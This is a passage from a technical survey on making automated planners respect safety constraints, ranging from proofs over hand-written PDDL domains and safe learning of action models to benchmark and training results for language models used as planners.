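2. The agent carries out only modelled actions, namely those in the plan, in the plan's order.
3. When an action's listed precondition is true, the action changes the relevant atoms exactly as its description lists.
4. Nothing else changes a relevant atom while the plan is running.
5. The plan is valid in the model, so the predicted trajectory satisfies the constraint.
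6. Every trajectory that satisfies the constraint avoids the harm that the user wanted to prevent.

### The proof

Let a₁, …, aₙ be the plan and s₀, …, sₙ the states the model predicts. For i < n, let rᵢ be the real state just before aᵢ₊₁ begins, and let rₙ be the real state when the plan ends. The claim is that rᵢ and sᵢ agree on every relevant atom for every i from 0 to n.

For i = 0, rᵢ and sᵢ agree by premise 1. Suppose that rᵢ₋₁ and sᵢ₋₁ agree. By premise 2, the agent's next action is aᵢ. The plan is valid in the model, so the precondition of aᵢ is true in sᵢ₋₁. It is also true in rᵢ₋₁, because all its atoms are relevant. By premise 3, the action changes the relevant atoms as predicted, and by premise 4, nothing else changes them. So rᵢ and sᵢ agree, which completes the induction.

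Whether a trajectory satisfies a temporal formula depends only on which of the formula's atoms are true in each state. The predicted trajectory satisfies the constraint by premise 5, so the real one does too. The proof does not use premise 6, but calling the result safe requires it.

Lifschitz proved a similar theorem about STRIPS in 1987, and the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* gives a computer-checked version. In that version, an action description is sound if, in every state where the precondition holds, the real action is possible, has all the listed effects and leaves every other atom unchanged. If the initial description is true and every action description is sound, the plan can be carried out and the real final state matches the predicted one. Applying the theorem to the first action, then the first two, and so on shows that every intermediate state also matches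 its prediction. Lifschitz's theorem requires the model to be right about every atom, but guaranteeing a constraint requires it to be right only about the relevant ones, so a constraint that protects the thesis can still be guaranteed if the model is wrong about the printer's ink.

The proof covers only the moments between actions. Suppose an action `move-to-tape(f)` puts a file on tape and removes it from the disk in a single step. In the model, the file is always either on the disk or on tape. But if the real program loads the file into memory, removes it from the disk and only then writes it to tape, a power cut before the write finishes destroys the file. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, suggests as a rule of thumb that one step should cover everything that happens until somebody can act again. In another paper, Thielscher distinguishes laws that hold at every instant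 from laws that may lapse briefly after an action. A safety condition that must hold at every instant needs a model with finer steps.

### Breaking each premise

In the table, the constraint requires the thesis always to be on disk or on tape. The goal is to remove it from the disk, except in the last row.

| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| 1. Correct initial state | The model lists the thesis as on tape, but somebody threw that tape away last year. The planner returns `delete(thesis)` alone. |
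| 2. Only modelled actions | The program that runs the plan has a clean-up routine of its own, which removes the thesis before the agent has archived it. |
| 3. Correct effects | The tape is full, so `archive(thesis)` writes nothing. The agent then deletes the file. |
| 4. No outside changes | Another user blanks the tape after the agent has archived the thesis. The agent then deletes the file. |
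| 5. Valid plan | A bug in the compiler leaves out the precondition it should have added to `delete(thesis)`, and the planner returns that action alone. |
| 6. Adequate formula | The agent encrypts the thesis with a key that nobody keeps. |

In the first five rows, the real trajectory reaches a state with no copy of the thesis, so it violates the constraint. A plan validator would catch only the compiler bug, since the other four plans are valid in the model it shares with the planner.

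The encryption example introduces an action `encrypt(f)`, which requires `exists(f)` and adds `encrypted(f)`. The action leaves `exists(f)` true, as real encryption does. Suppose the user wants to stop other people reading the thesis and gives the goal `encrypted(thesis)`. The one-action plan `encrypt(thesis)` achieves it. If the program picks a random key and discards it, the user has lost the thesis just as if the agent had deleted it. Yet the model gives the correct truth values for both atoms in the constraint, and the constraint holds in every real state.

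The formula was adequate in the original domain, where no action could ruin a file without removing it. Adding `encrypt` made it inadequate, although the formula is unchanged and the proof is still valid. So anyone who extends a domain has to reconsider the old constraints as well as describe the new action correctly. Here the fix is to add a predicate for a copy that the user can open, and to make every action that affects such a copy update the predicate.

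### Unlisted preconditions

The full tape is an instance of the qualification problem, the difficulty of listing everything that must be true for an action to work. McCarthy (1977) introduced the problem in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat for two, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. PDDL3 can express this rule as an `always` constraint. The puzzle assumes that people can cross a river by boat, but a rowboat may leak or have no oars. However many such conditions the modeller adds, a critic can think of another. McCarthy's example is a diesel boat whose exhaust is blocked by dung from a passing hawk.

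The standard model of the puzzle records only how many missionaries, cannibals and boats are on the starting bank, and a solution takes eleven crossings. In his later paper *Circumscription*, McCarthy imagines somebody who refuses to accept this model and proposes walking to a bridge upstream, because the puzzle doesn't rule one out, and then taking a helicopter. When told the solution, he objects that the boat may leak or a sea monster may swallow it. The bridge and the helicopter are actions missing from the model, so the planner misses an easier plan but nobody is harmed. A leak would mean that the model has the effects of rowing wrong, and a sea monster would be an outside change, so either could drown the travellers.

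McCarthy proposed a form of reasoning called circumscription, in which a program assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. Further facts can overturn a conclusion reached this way, which never happens in ordinary logic. He regarded such conclusions as legitimate inferences in a puzzle but only as conjectures in real life.

Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, use another of McCarthy's examples, a car that will not start because somebody has put a potato in its tailpipe. They note that there may be too many such conditions to write down or to check before every action, and that the language may lack the words for some of them. They set the last problem aside. For the other two, they suggest relying on general laws, such as that no engine runs with a blocked exhaust. The program works out the result of an action and treats the action as impossible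 if the result breaks a law that the modeller has marked as able to block that action.

A missing precondition threatens safety mainly when a later step depends on the action having worked. An agent that archives a thesis before deleting it will destroy the only copy if `archive(thesis)` fails unnoticed, whereas the thesis survives if `delete(thesis)` fails because another program has locked the file. A modeller with limited time should therefore check most carefully the actions that keep a constraint true.

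### Unlisted effects

The ramification problem is the corresponding difficulty with effects. An action may have few direct effects, but these can set off long chains of indirect ones. In Thielscher's example, flipping a switch turns off a light, somebody walks into a chair in the dark, the chair falls into a television, and the television implodes and sets off the fire alarm.

Thielscher also counts how many action descriptions a modeller would need to specify indirect effects by hand. Suppose that one switch belongs to n circuits, each with a second switch and a bulb that lights only when both switches are on. With one description for each combination of switch positions, the modeller needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ descriptions just for flipping the shared switch. For twenty circuits, that is over two million. PDDL's conditional effects reduce this to a few lines per bulb, but the modeller still has to know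 about every bulb. A new law, such as one describing a light sensor that reacts to one of the bulbs, can require changes to many existing descriptions.

The alternative is to state the laws once and let a program derive the indirect effects. But "the bulb is on if and only if both switches are on" does not determine what happens when somebody closes the first switch with the second already closed. The bulb could come on, or the second switch could jump open, and both results obey the law. Thielscher's method therefore also requires a specification of which things can influence which others. Weld and Etzioni avoid the issue by banning general laws, so every action description must list every change. They call this unpalatable but standard in planning.

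Ginsberg and Smith point out that the same law can create either problem. A potato in the tailpipe may stop a car from starting, or the exhaust may blow the potato out, and the law about blocked exhausts does not determine which. The corresponding law in the file domain is that a tape holds only so much data. One tape drive might respond to a full tape by writing nothing, leaving the thesis without a backup. Another might overwrite the oldest file, which keeps the thesis safe but destroys the last copy of some other file. The modeller has to find out which kind of drive it is, because searching the model will not reveal it.

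### A pessimistic model is enough

The proof needs a weaker assumption than premise 3, because a model error matters only if it hides a violation. If exact prediction were necessary, these two problems would leave little hope for any guarantee outside a puzzle.

Both `exists(thesis)` and `on-tape(thesis)` help to satisfy the rule about the thesis. If the thesis has a backup that the model omits, the planner makes a second one, which does no harm, so the closed-world assumption errs on the safe side here. But the same assumption can hide a violation of the rule that the marks must never be readable. If the marks are readable and nobody has recorded this, the planner treats them as protected.

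When an action's outcome is uncertain, the model can list several possible next states instead of one. A pessimistic description of `archive(thesis)` has two outcomes, one with a copy on tape and one without. The planner accepts a plan only if every predicted trajectory satisfies the constraint. Archiving and then deleting fails because one of its two trajectories ends with no copy. If the agent can check the tape, it can make deletion conditional on finding the copy. Otherwise, the planner finds no acceptable plan and the thesis stays on the disk.

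Researchers in verification, who prove that circuits and programs behave as specified, have a precise version of this idea. It relates each state r of the real system to one or more states m of the model. As Grumberg (2002) explains in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, this is a simulation relation if it meets three conditions:

- Every initial state of the system is related to some initial state of the model.
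- Related states agree on the atoms that matter.
- If r is related to m and the system can move from r to r′, the model can move from m to some m′ that is related to r′.

For a planner, the two moves in the last condition must also result from the same action. The conditions let us match any real trajectory, step by step, with a model trajectory that has the same relevant atoms in every state. So if every model trajectory satisfies the constraint, every real trajectory does too. Verification researchers call such a model an over-approximation, because it may also have trajectories that the system could never follow.

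In *Model Checking and Abstraction*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994) build over-approximations by merging states. Suppose a tape has between 0 and 1,000 gigabytes free, and a modeller replaces the number with two values, *full* and *room*. The model must allow a move between two merged states whenever any of the real states inside them allow it, so archiving a file when there is *room* can lead to either *room* or *full*. An agent in this model could therefore archive a million files without filling the tape. This is impossible in reality, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the constraint must hold on the impossible trajectories as well as the real ones. Adding more moves doesn't weaken it either, so Clarke and colleagues can derive a rough model directly from a program's text without building the exact one.

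A rough model can raise false alarms. A formula that is true in the over-approximation is also true of the system, but if it is false there, it may be true or false of the system. The usual remedy, which Grumberg describes, is to add detail until the answer is clear. With the tape, the modeller could go back to counting gigabytes.

Some useful properties do not carry over from the model to the real system at all. One of Grumberg's examples is that a system can return to its reset state from any state, and the condition that the original files stay recoverable is similar. An over-approximation may include a recovery that the real machine cannot perform, so such a property can hold in the model and fail in reality. Reaching the goal is uncertain for the same reason, because an action that the model allows may be impossible in reality and leave the agent stuck partway through its plan. As with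 a power cut, an `always` constraint still holds at that point, but a requirement to protect the marks again may not be met.

A pessimistic model can also replace premise 4. The modeller can let another user blank the tape after any step, and the planner will then return no plan that deletes the thesis unless the agent can first lock the tape away. A model in which anything may change at any time over-approximates every system, but no plan with even one action can satisfy the rule about the thesis in such a model. The modeller therefore has to rule out some changes to get a plan that does anything, and may be wrong that they can't happen.

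### Is the guarantee trivial?

One might object that the proof establishes very little, because its conclusion follows almost immediately from the premises that the model predicts the relevant atoms correctly and that the plan satisfies the constraint in the model. On this view, the guarantee comes entirely from the modeller's description of the domain. A second theorem on the Archive of Formal Proofs page, about PDDL, illustrates the point. It needs no premise that the action descriptions are correct, because it defines each action as whatever its PDDL description does. McCarthy makes a related complaint about puzzles, writing that it would be "cheating" to add that there is no other way across the river and that nothing can go wrong with the boat, which is the kind of clause a closed domain includes.

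The modeller does supply all the knowledge about the world, but the objection doesn't account for the difference between checking actions and checking plans. With ten actions and five relevant atoms, the modeller must answer fifty questions, each about what one action does to one atom. If all ten actions are applicable at every step, there are ten million seven-step plans. A modeller who has answered all fifty questions correctly may still not know whether any of those plans passes through a forbidden state.

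The history of verification supports this reply. Clarke and colleagues recall that in 1983 their method could check a communication protocol with 20 states. Once it could handle several thousand states, it found subtle errors even in fairly small protocols and circuit designs. Later versions reached 10²⁰ states and then more than 10¹⁰⁰, and with abstraction they verified a circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states. Like planning domains, these systems have parts that are easy to describe but far too many combinations to examine by hand.

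A planner can also search for violations on purpose. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, ask it for a plan that reaches the goal and breaks the safety property on the way. In the file domain, one would keep the goal of removing the thesis and add

```
(:constraints
  (sometime (and (not (on-disk thesis))
                 (not (on-tape thesis)))))
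```

The planner returns `delete(thesis)`, so the goal alone does not protect the file. If a complete search had found no plan that deletes the file, the goal alone would rule out the violation, at least from that initial state.

Keeping the goal in the search prevents misleading results. In one of Shrinah and Eder's examples, a search without a goal finds that starting a microwave oven with the door open leads to an error. That action doesn't heat the food, so a planner with the goal of heating it would close the door first. A designer who tried to remove the supposed fault might restrict the model needlessly.

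Shrinah and Eder also exclude plans with unnecessary steps. Otherwise, a planner asked to print a document and break the rule about the thesis could print the document and also delete the thesis. Their result therefore applies only to planners that never add unnecessary steps, though a correct planner may add them. Enforcing the rule as a hard constraint avoids this limitation, because the planner then rejects the deletion whether or not the goal requires it.

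## Constraints on planners that learn a symbolic model

In a hand-written domain, a person decides what each action does to each atom. A program can instead learn this from records of past plans, but the guarantee then depends on how the program fills the gaps in those records. Most such programs look for a model consistent with the records, meaning one that could have produced them. Juba, Le and Stern (2021) point out in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* that consistency ensures little. A model with correct effects and no preconditions is consistent with every record of a successful plan, but a planner using it may try to print a file that is not readable.

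In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) aimed to learn a model whose plans never fail. They had in mind agents that cannot replan after a failure, such as tiny robots delivering a drug inside a human body. Such an agent also cannot experiment, so it has to learn from the trajectories of plans that others have carried out.

### Learning only what the records prove

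A literal is an atom or its negation. For each action, Stern and Juba's algorithm starts by listing every literal as a precondition and no literal as an effect. It then goes through the recorded uses of the action. Each record gives the state s before the action and the state s′ after it, and the algorithm applies two rules:

- If a literal is false in s, remove it from the preconditions, because the action worked without it.
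- If a literal is false in s and true in s′, add it to the effects.

An action's learned preconditions are all the literals that were true before every recorded use of the action, and its learned effects are all the changes that occurred in at least one use. The learned model may list too many preconditions and too few effects.

Stern and Juba call a learned model M′ safe with respect to the real model M if the following holds for every state s and action a:

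if M′ allows a in s, then M also allows a in s, and a leads to the same state in both models.

The implication runs only from the learned model to the real one, so M′ may forbid actions that are really possible. (The wording of the proof by Juba and colleagues twice reverses the relation between the two sets of preconditions, but their formula has it the right way round.)

The algorithm produces a safe model if the records are complete and correct, each action has a single outcome, and preconditions and effects are plain lists of literals. A real precondition is true before every recorded use of the action, so the algorithm never removes it. The learned model therefore allows an action only where the real model does. Every learned effect is real, because only the action could have caused the change. The algorithm can miss a real effect only if the literal was already true before every recorded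 use. In that case the literal remains a learned precondition, so the learned model allows the action only where the missing effect would change nothing.

Trajectory constraints then carry over by the same induction as in a hand-written domain. If the real initial state matches the model's, any plan that is valid in the learned model passes through exactly the states the model predicts, so every constraint over the given predicates that the plan satisfies in the model also holds in reality. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that conventional safety conditions enforced during planning "carry over to the actual execution". Of the six premises in the earlier proof, only the one about correct effects now follows from the data, and the other five must still be assumed.

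A safe action model is nearly the opposite of an over-approximation, because it may lack moves that the real system has. The guarantee still holds because the planner chooses the actions. Leaving an action out removes some plans, but the model still shows what the remaining plans do. A safe model can also show that something is possible in the real system, which an over-approximation cannot. For example, if the model contains a way to recover a deleted file, the real system has one too.

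### A precondition learned by accident

Suppose the records come from careful users who have only ever deleted files with a copy on tape, and who archive each file once. The algorithm learns the following:

- `archive(f)` requires `exists(f)` and ¬`on-tape(f)`, and adds `on-tape(f)`.
- `delete(f)` requires `exists(f)` and `on-tape(f)`, and removes `exists(f)`.

If a user asks the planner to remove the thesis from the disk, it archives the thesis before deleting it, even without a constraint. The program seems to have learned the users' rule about backups. Then somebody deletes an old shopping list that was never on tape. Because `on-tape(f)` was false before that deletion, the algorithm removes it from the preconditions.

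| Recorded deletions | Learned preconditions of `delete(f)` | Shortest plan without the constraint | Shortest plan with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only files on tape | `exists(f)`, `on-tape(f)` | archive, delete | archive, delete |
| The same, plus the shopping list | `exists(f)` | delete | archive, delete |

The new description of `delete` matches the hand-written one exactly, and a planner using it destroys the only copy of the thesis unless it is also given the explicit constraint. Compiling that constraint away prevents the deletion by putting `on-tape(thesis)` back into the precondition. A correct model can therefore still allow harmful plans. "Safe" here means that the model's predictions can be trusted, including the prediction that a deletion will succeed.

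More data can only weaken this accidental protection, since new records never add a precondition to an action already in the model. One careless deletion among a million careful ones is enough to remove a protective precondition, because it shows that the action is possible without it. The algorithm also cannot distinguish useful accidental preconditions from useless ones. If the printer happened to be on during every recorded deletion, the learned `delete` action also requires the printer to be on.

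### What the caution costs

A planner with a safe model fails to solve some problems that have solutions. If it learns from the careful users' records, it cannot delete a temporary file without first putting the file on tape, or use an action that never appears in the records. Juba and colleagues prove that no safe learner could allow more on the same evidence. Allowing anything more would be wrong in at least one model that fits the records, and that model might be the real one.

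The original algorithm treats `delete(thesis)` and `delete(notes)` as unrelated actions, so it needs records of both. Juba and colleagues' version, SAM, learns descriptions with variables, so deleting one file provides evidence about deleting any other. SAM assumes that each parameter of a recorded action stands for a different object. Without this assumption, the evidence can be ambiguous. For example, if an action with two file parameters has only ever been run with the same file in both places, and that file ended up locked, the records do not show which parameter's file the action locks. An extended version of SAM therefore allows the action on two different files only if both are already locked. To express such restrictions in PDDL, it may need exponentially many variants of an action.

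Juba and colleagues also bound how much data SAM needs before refusals become rare. They assume that the recorded problems are a random sample of the problems the agent will face. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model can solve all but a fraction ε of those problems if the number of trajectories is at least

(1/ε)(2K ln 3 + ln(1/δ)).

K counts the ways to fill each predicate's variables with the parameters of each action. In their example of a truck that delivers packages, K is 6, so 324 trajectories are enough for ε = δ = 5%. The file domain has two predicates and two actions with one parameter each, so K is 4 and 236 trajectories are enough, however many files there are. ε and δ concern only how often the planner refuses. The model is safe for any set of correct records, even a small or unrepresentative one.

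In practice, SAM needed far less data. It recovered the real model from a single trajectory in eleven of twelve competition domains, and from two trajectories in the twelfth, a domain about parking cars. FAMA, a learner without a safety guarantee, needed up to four. On the largest floor-painting problem, SAM needed 16 recorded actions and FAMA needed 52.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Juba and colleagues stopped each run when the learned model matched the real one, and a user who lacks the real model cannot make that comparison. Their trajectories also came from a planner that considered only its goal, whereas people avoid some actions because they are harmful. Learning an action's true preconditions from records of human work may therefore take much longer.

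### Conditional effects, numbers and chance

Conditional effects make the data less conclusive. Suppose one record shows `clean-up` removing a file that is old and large, and another shows it sparing a file that is neither. Either property could be the condition. The algorithm by Mordoch, Scala and colleagues then allows `clean-up` only on files that have both properties or neither, because both explanations predict the same result for those files. They prove that the number of trajectories any safe learner needs can grow exponentially with the number of literals in a condition. A person therefore has to limit the number of literals in advance, and the guarantee no longer applies if a real condition exceeds that limit.

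*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) handles numerical conditions by allowing an action only within the range of values in the records. If people have archived files with 200 and 500 gigabytes free on the tape, the model allows archiving at any value in between. With several variables, the range is the smallest convex region containing all the recorded points. The paper's first algorithm leaves an action out until it has at least n + 1 suitably different records for n variables, but an improved version needs only one. The safety guarantee assumes that the calculations contain no numerical error, which could matter for a constraint that a plan only just satisfies.

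An agent that learns while it acts gives up part of the guarantee. In *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026), the agent keeps both a safe model and an optimistic one. It plans with the safe model first, tries the optimistic model if that yields no plan, and explores if that fails too. On nine benchmark domains, the agent learned accurate models in fewer than 100 attempts at problems.

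The optimistic model keeps every effect that the records have not ruled out. If every renamed file in the records was already on tape, the model lists `on-tape(f)` as an effect of renaming. A planner could then rename the thesis instead of archiving it, and delete it. This plan would satisfy the backup constraint in the model but destroy the only copy. An agent that must respect the constraint should therefore not use the optimistic model or explore where such a mistake would be irreversible.

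When actions have random outcomes, even the safe approach gives a weaker guarantee. Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, guarantee only a success rate close to or better than that of the agents in the records.

### Keeping every model that fits

SAM returns a single model. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) tracks all the models that fit the records, a set known as a version space. It stores only the boundaries of this set and derives two models from them. The sound model is the same as Stern and Juba's safe model, so all its plans work. The complete model includes every transition that any fitting model allows, and may list several outcomes for one action. Its plans may fail, but if it has no plan for a problem, none exists.

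With both models, a user can find out why the planner returned no plan. If even the complete model has no plan that removes the thesis and keeps a copy, more records will not help. If only the sound model lacks such a plan, more records might help. The complete model also suits Shrinah and Eder's search for violations because it is an over-approximation. If it has no plan that destroys the thesis, neither does the real domain.

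The two models converge as records accumulate. When their boundaries meet, the program has found the real model and can detect that it has. This check, which SAM's users lack, requires evidence of failure, because successful deletions show which literals are unnecessary but only a failed attempt can confirm that one is necessary.

A version space can also reveal that an assumption is wrong. Suppose `archive(notes)` writes nothing because the tape is full, and the model has no predicate for a full tape. Earlier records show that archiving adds `on-tape(f)`, but the new record shows that it does not. No model with a single outcome per action fits both, so the version space becomes empty. Aineto and Scala treat this as a sign either of errors in the records or of a real model outside the set they consider. SAM would not detect the conflict, because its rules never remove an effect. It would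 still predict that archiving works, so a planner could delete the thesis after a failed backup. However, a non-empty version space doesn't prove that the assumptions hold, since the tape may never have filled up during recording.

### Errors and gaps in the records

A single misread record can also make SAM learn a false effect. If a sensor wrongly reports that a file was not on tape before someone renamed it, SAM learns that renaming a file puts it on tape. Juba and colleagues expected their method could handle random errors if every atom had the same error rate or each rate was known, but the model would then be safe only with high probability.

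*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) scores hypotheses instead of eliminating them. Each wrong prediction multiplies a hypothesis's score by ε, and each condition in the hypothesis multiplies it by α, where ε and α are both below 1. The program, OHCAM, uses the hypothesis with the highest score. One misreading lowers the true hypothesis's score but does not discard it. OHCAM solved substantially more tasks than earlier methods on six benchmark domains, and it worked on a robot arm. It is meant to learn, for example, that wiping a plate knocks off a can standing on it.

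The same tolerance can hide a rare effect. Suppose `clean-up` once destroyed a file under an unusual combination of two conditions. A hypothesis that includes both conditions has its score multiplied by α², and one that treats the event as a misreading has its score multiplied by ε. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the misreading hypothesis has the larger factor, 0.05 against 0.01. After a second such loss its factor falls to 0.0025, and the program adopts the conditions. Waiting for a second loss is sensible when learning about plates, but not when the file could be a user's only copy of a thesis.

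Missing values are easier to handle than wrong ones because the records show which values are missing. *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (2024) shows that if the records always hide some atom, no safe model can allow any action, since that atom might be a precondition of every action. Le, Juba and Stern therefore assume that whenever an action succeeds although some literal is false, the records show that literal's atom both before and after the action with probability at least η. Their simpler algorithm then needs up to 1/η times as many trajectories as with complete records. If each value is visible half the time, independently of the others, η is 1/4 and the algorithm needs up to four times as many.

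The second algorithm, EPI-SAM, also uses evidence that spans several actions, which may not show which of two actions caused a change. The planner then has to find a plan that reaches the goal whichever explanation is true. It must also check trajectory constraints under each explanation, because a plan that is certain to reach its goal may still pass through states that the model cannot fully predict.

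Records may also leave out part of an action, such as which file somebody archived. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) and *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (2026) address this problem. In *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability*, Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues (2026) learn action models from sequences of images in which some images are missing or show only part of the scene. On six visual domains, their method consistently recovered relevant parts of the real model. This is useful for planning, but it does not guarantee that every action the learned model allows will have the predicted result.

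### Predicates that the program invents

A person supplies the predicates for all the safe learners above. If a missing predicate affects what actions do, as with the full tape, the learned model may be wrong. If it matters only to the user, the model can be perfectly accurate, but the user still can't state a constraint that needs it.

Some learners make up their own predicates, a process called predicate invention. LOCM, for example, needs only sequences of actions as input. It builds a small automaton for each type of object, and the automaton's states take the place of predicates. In the file domain, nothing would lead such a learner to invent `on-tape`, the predicate needed to protect the thesis. Users can archive or delete any file on the disk whether or not it has a copy, so the same sequences of actions are possible in both cases.

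Other systems, such as LatPlan, learn their atoms from images. Images can contain evidence of facts that do not affect which actions are available, but the learned atoms have no names. Someone has to solve the symbol grounding problem by working out which combination of atoms means, for example, that the thesis is on tape. If the match is wrong in unusual lighting, the planner will enforce the wrong condition even if it works correctly. Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues list LOCM and LatPlan among the learners that do not guarantee that their plans can be carried out.

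### Writing goals for an unfamiliar model

Even with a good vocabulary, the person who writes the goal may not know it. Traditionally, people developed the model and the goal together. In their position paper on learned planning models, Klassen and colleagues argue that separating the two makes incomplete goals more likely. They describe six situations that can lead to one:

1. The model matches the world, but the person does not realise that a side effect is possible. Someone who tells a robot to move may not think of the vase in its way.
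2. The person understands both the world and the model but not how they correspond, for example how small an object must be to count as `small`.
3. The person does not know which predicates exist, and so cannot express the whole goal.
4. The model has no predicate for the side effect.
5. The model wrongly shows the side effect as impossible, and the person relies on that.
6. The person expects the system to fill in common sense, such as not injuring people.

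Someone who writes a model by hand has to think about the relevant part of the world and choose the predicates, which makes the first three less likely. Learned models may also bring in more untrained users, who are more likely to expect common sense. The same problems affect constraints. A user who has never heard of `on-tape` cannot write the backup rule, even if the planner could enforce it.

Safe action model learning deals only with side effects that the model wrongly rules out, and only for the given predicates. A user cannot find out from it what `small` means or that a vase is in the way.

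Klassen and colleagues also see an advantage in learned models, since a large vocabulary can expose side effects that nobody mentioned. This works only if the learner learns more than its current task requires, so they call for learners that pick up effects irrelevant to any particular goal. They also call for planning benchmarks that test safety, since the standard ones are built as if the goal covers everything the user wants.

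However, safe learning needs more trajectories when the vocabulary is larger, because every new predicate is another possible precondition that must be ruled out from the records. If the file domain had a hundred predicates about files instead of two, the bound for ε = δ = 5% would rise from 236 trajectories to 8,849.

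## Constraints on language models used as planners

A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, can plan without learning a domain model from records. The user describes the disk, the tape drive and the goal in English, which is far easier than writing PDDL, and adds the safety rule as one more sentence. The model then returns a list of actions. Unlike a symbolic planner, however, it has no built-in step that checks each action against the rule, so whether the plan obeys the rule depends on the system around the model.

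### Where the guarantee comes from

Researchers have tried three designs. In one, the language model proposes a plan and a validator tests it against a domain model and constraints that people wrote. If the language model proposes `delete(thesis)` alone, the validator finds a state with no copy of the thesis and rejects the plan. The proof for closed domains does not depend on who or what produced the plan, so it covers every plan the validator accepts. The drawback is that a language model may never propose a valid plan, whereas a symbolic planner that searches exhaustively will eventually find one if one exists.

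In another design, the language model writes the PDDL, or only the constraints, and an ordinary planner solves the problem. The plan is then guaranteed to satisfy the formula, but the formula may not express what the user meant. If the language model gets any facts wrong, a validator that reads the same file will use the same wrong facts.

In the remaining design, developers train the language model on plans that satisfy the constraints, and nothing checks its output when it is in use. No theorem guarantees that its plans will satisfy the constraints, and the only evidence is how often it violated them in tests.

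### Rules stated in plain language

Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *LEXICON*, tested whether language models can plan under PDDL3 constraints written in English. Their program, LexiCon, first computes a shortest plan for an unconstrained problem. It then adds constraints that make the shortest plan longer but leave the problem solvable, and translates everything into English with fixed templates. A symbolic checker tests the answers.

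In one problem, an agent has to reach a red ball, which takes four actions if it goes through a green door. The constraints require the green door to stay locked, the agent to be in room 1 at some point, and a purple box to be in room 3 at that moment or later. The agent starts in room 1, so the condition about the box applies from the start. The agent therefore has to carry the box and take a longer route through other doors, and the shortest plan has 14 actions.

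Three language models failed this problem in different ways. OpenAI's o3 had the agent pick up the box without facing it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had it put the box down in front of a door, where there was no free space. Both actions break a precondition. DeepSeek's R1 ignored the constraint about the box.

LexiCon covers five environments, and each language model attempted 30 problems per environment at each number of constraints. In the blocks domain, o3 found a shortest plan for 76% of the problems with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. With ten constraints, most models usually failed to find a valid plan of any length.

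These figures reflect more than whether a model obeys the constraints. They count only the shortest plans, although a user worried about safety would accept a longer one. Extra constraints also lengthen the shortest plan, which makes planning harder.

Newer language models have replaced all of those in LexiCon. In *SLoSa*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested two models from 2026 on 200 prompts from four planning domains. Each problem had a PDDL3 constraint that ruled out the plan a planner would otherwise have returned.

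| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plan | 26.5% | 31.0% |
| Action with a false precondition | 73.0% | 55.5% |
| Broken constraint | 0.5% | 0% |
| Goal not reached | 0% | 3.5% |
| Unreadable answer | 0% | 10.0% |

The success rates probably understate what these models can do, because the models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. An older model, GPT-5.2, did much better in a test reported in *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It solved all 96 large problems in two of the same domains, averaging about 102 seconds each, while the symbolic planner OPTIC solved 53 within its five-minute limit. But that test compared speed on large problems, not compliance with rules.

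The low rate of broken constraints also needs careful interpretation, because the checker stops at the first kind of error it finds and so never tests a plan with an impossible action against the constraint. Among plans that the agent could carry out, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 54 broke the constraint, and none of Claude Sonnet 5's 69 did. The sample is small and may lean towards easier problems, but it suggests that when these models produce a workable plan, they usually follow a rule in the prompt.

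### Training a language model to obey

SafeGen-LLM and SLoSa both train small language models to plan under PDDL3 constraints. A symbolic planner solves the training problems, and a validator confirms the solutions. The language model first learns to imitate these plans. In a second stage, it writes several plans for each problem, the validator grades them, and training makes the higher-graded plans more likely.

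SafeGen-LLM and SLoSa grade failed plans differently. SafeGen-LLM grades a plan that breaks a safety constraint below a plan with an impossible action. SLoSa grades the plan with the impossible action lower, because such a plan has no complete trajectory to check. Both methods grade a safe plan that misses the goal above these two kinds of failure.

SafeGen-LLM's largest language model, Qwen3-14B, solved at most 2% of the problems in any domain before training. Afterwards it solved 95.5% of 200 new problems and broke a constraint in 0.5%. When Fan and colleagues gave it the same problems in English instead of PDDL3, the only format used in training, the success rate fell to 84% and the rate of broken constraints rose to 4%.

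Xu and colleagues also measured how much the choice of training plans matters. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, by imitation on three equal-sized sets of plans.

| Training plans | Plans that reached the goal | Of these, plans that broke a stated constraint |
|---|---|---|
| From problems without constraints | 17.5% | 80.0% |
| From problems with constraints, half of which did not affect the plan | 56.0% | 5.4% |
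| From problems with constraints that all affected the plan | 59.5% | 0.8% |

Training only on plans that reach a goal produced a planner that mostly ignored the rules in its prompt. Most standard planning benchmarks have no hard constraints, so they are poor material for training a planner to follow such rules.

The low violation rates are weak evidence of how the models would handle unfamiliar rules. Fan and colleagues trained and tested on the same four domains with the same families of constraints, although they describe their results as generalisation across domains. Each domain also had only 50 test problems, and finding no violations in 50 problems is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%.

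A validator can catch the remaining violations. SafePilot, which both groups used, sends the validator's error report back to the language model and asks for another plan. With SafePilot, the trained Qwen3-14B solved 97.5% of the problems in an average of 1.16 attempts, while the untrained version solved 25% and averaged 4.13 attempts. Training makes this retry loop practical, but the guarantee for accepted plans still comes from the validator.

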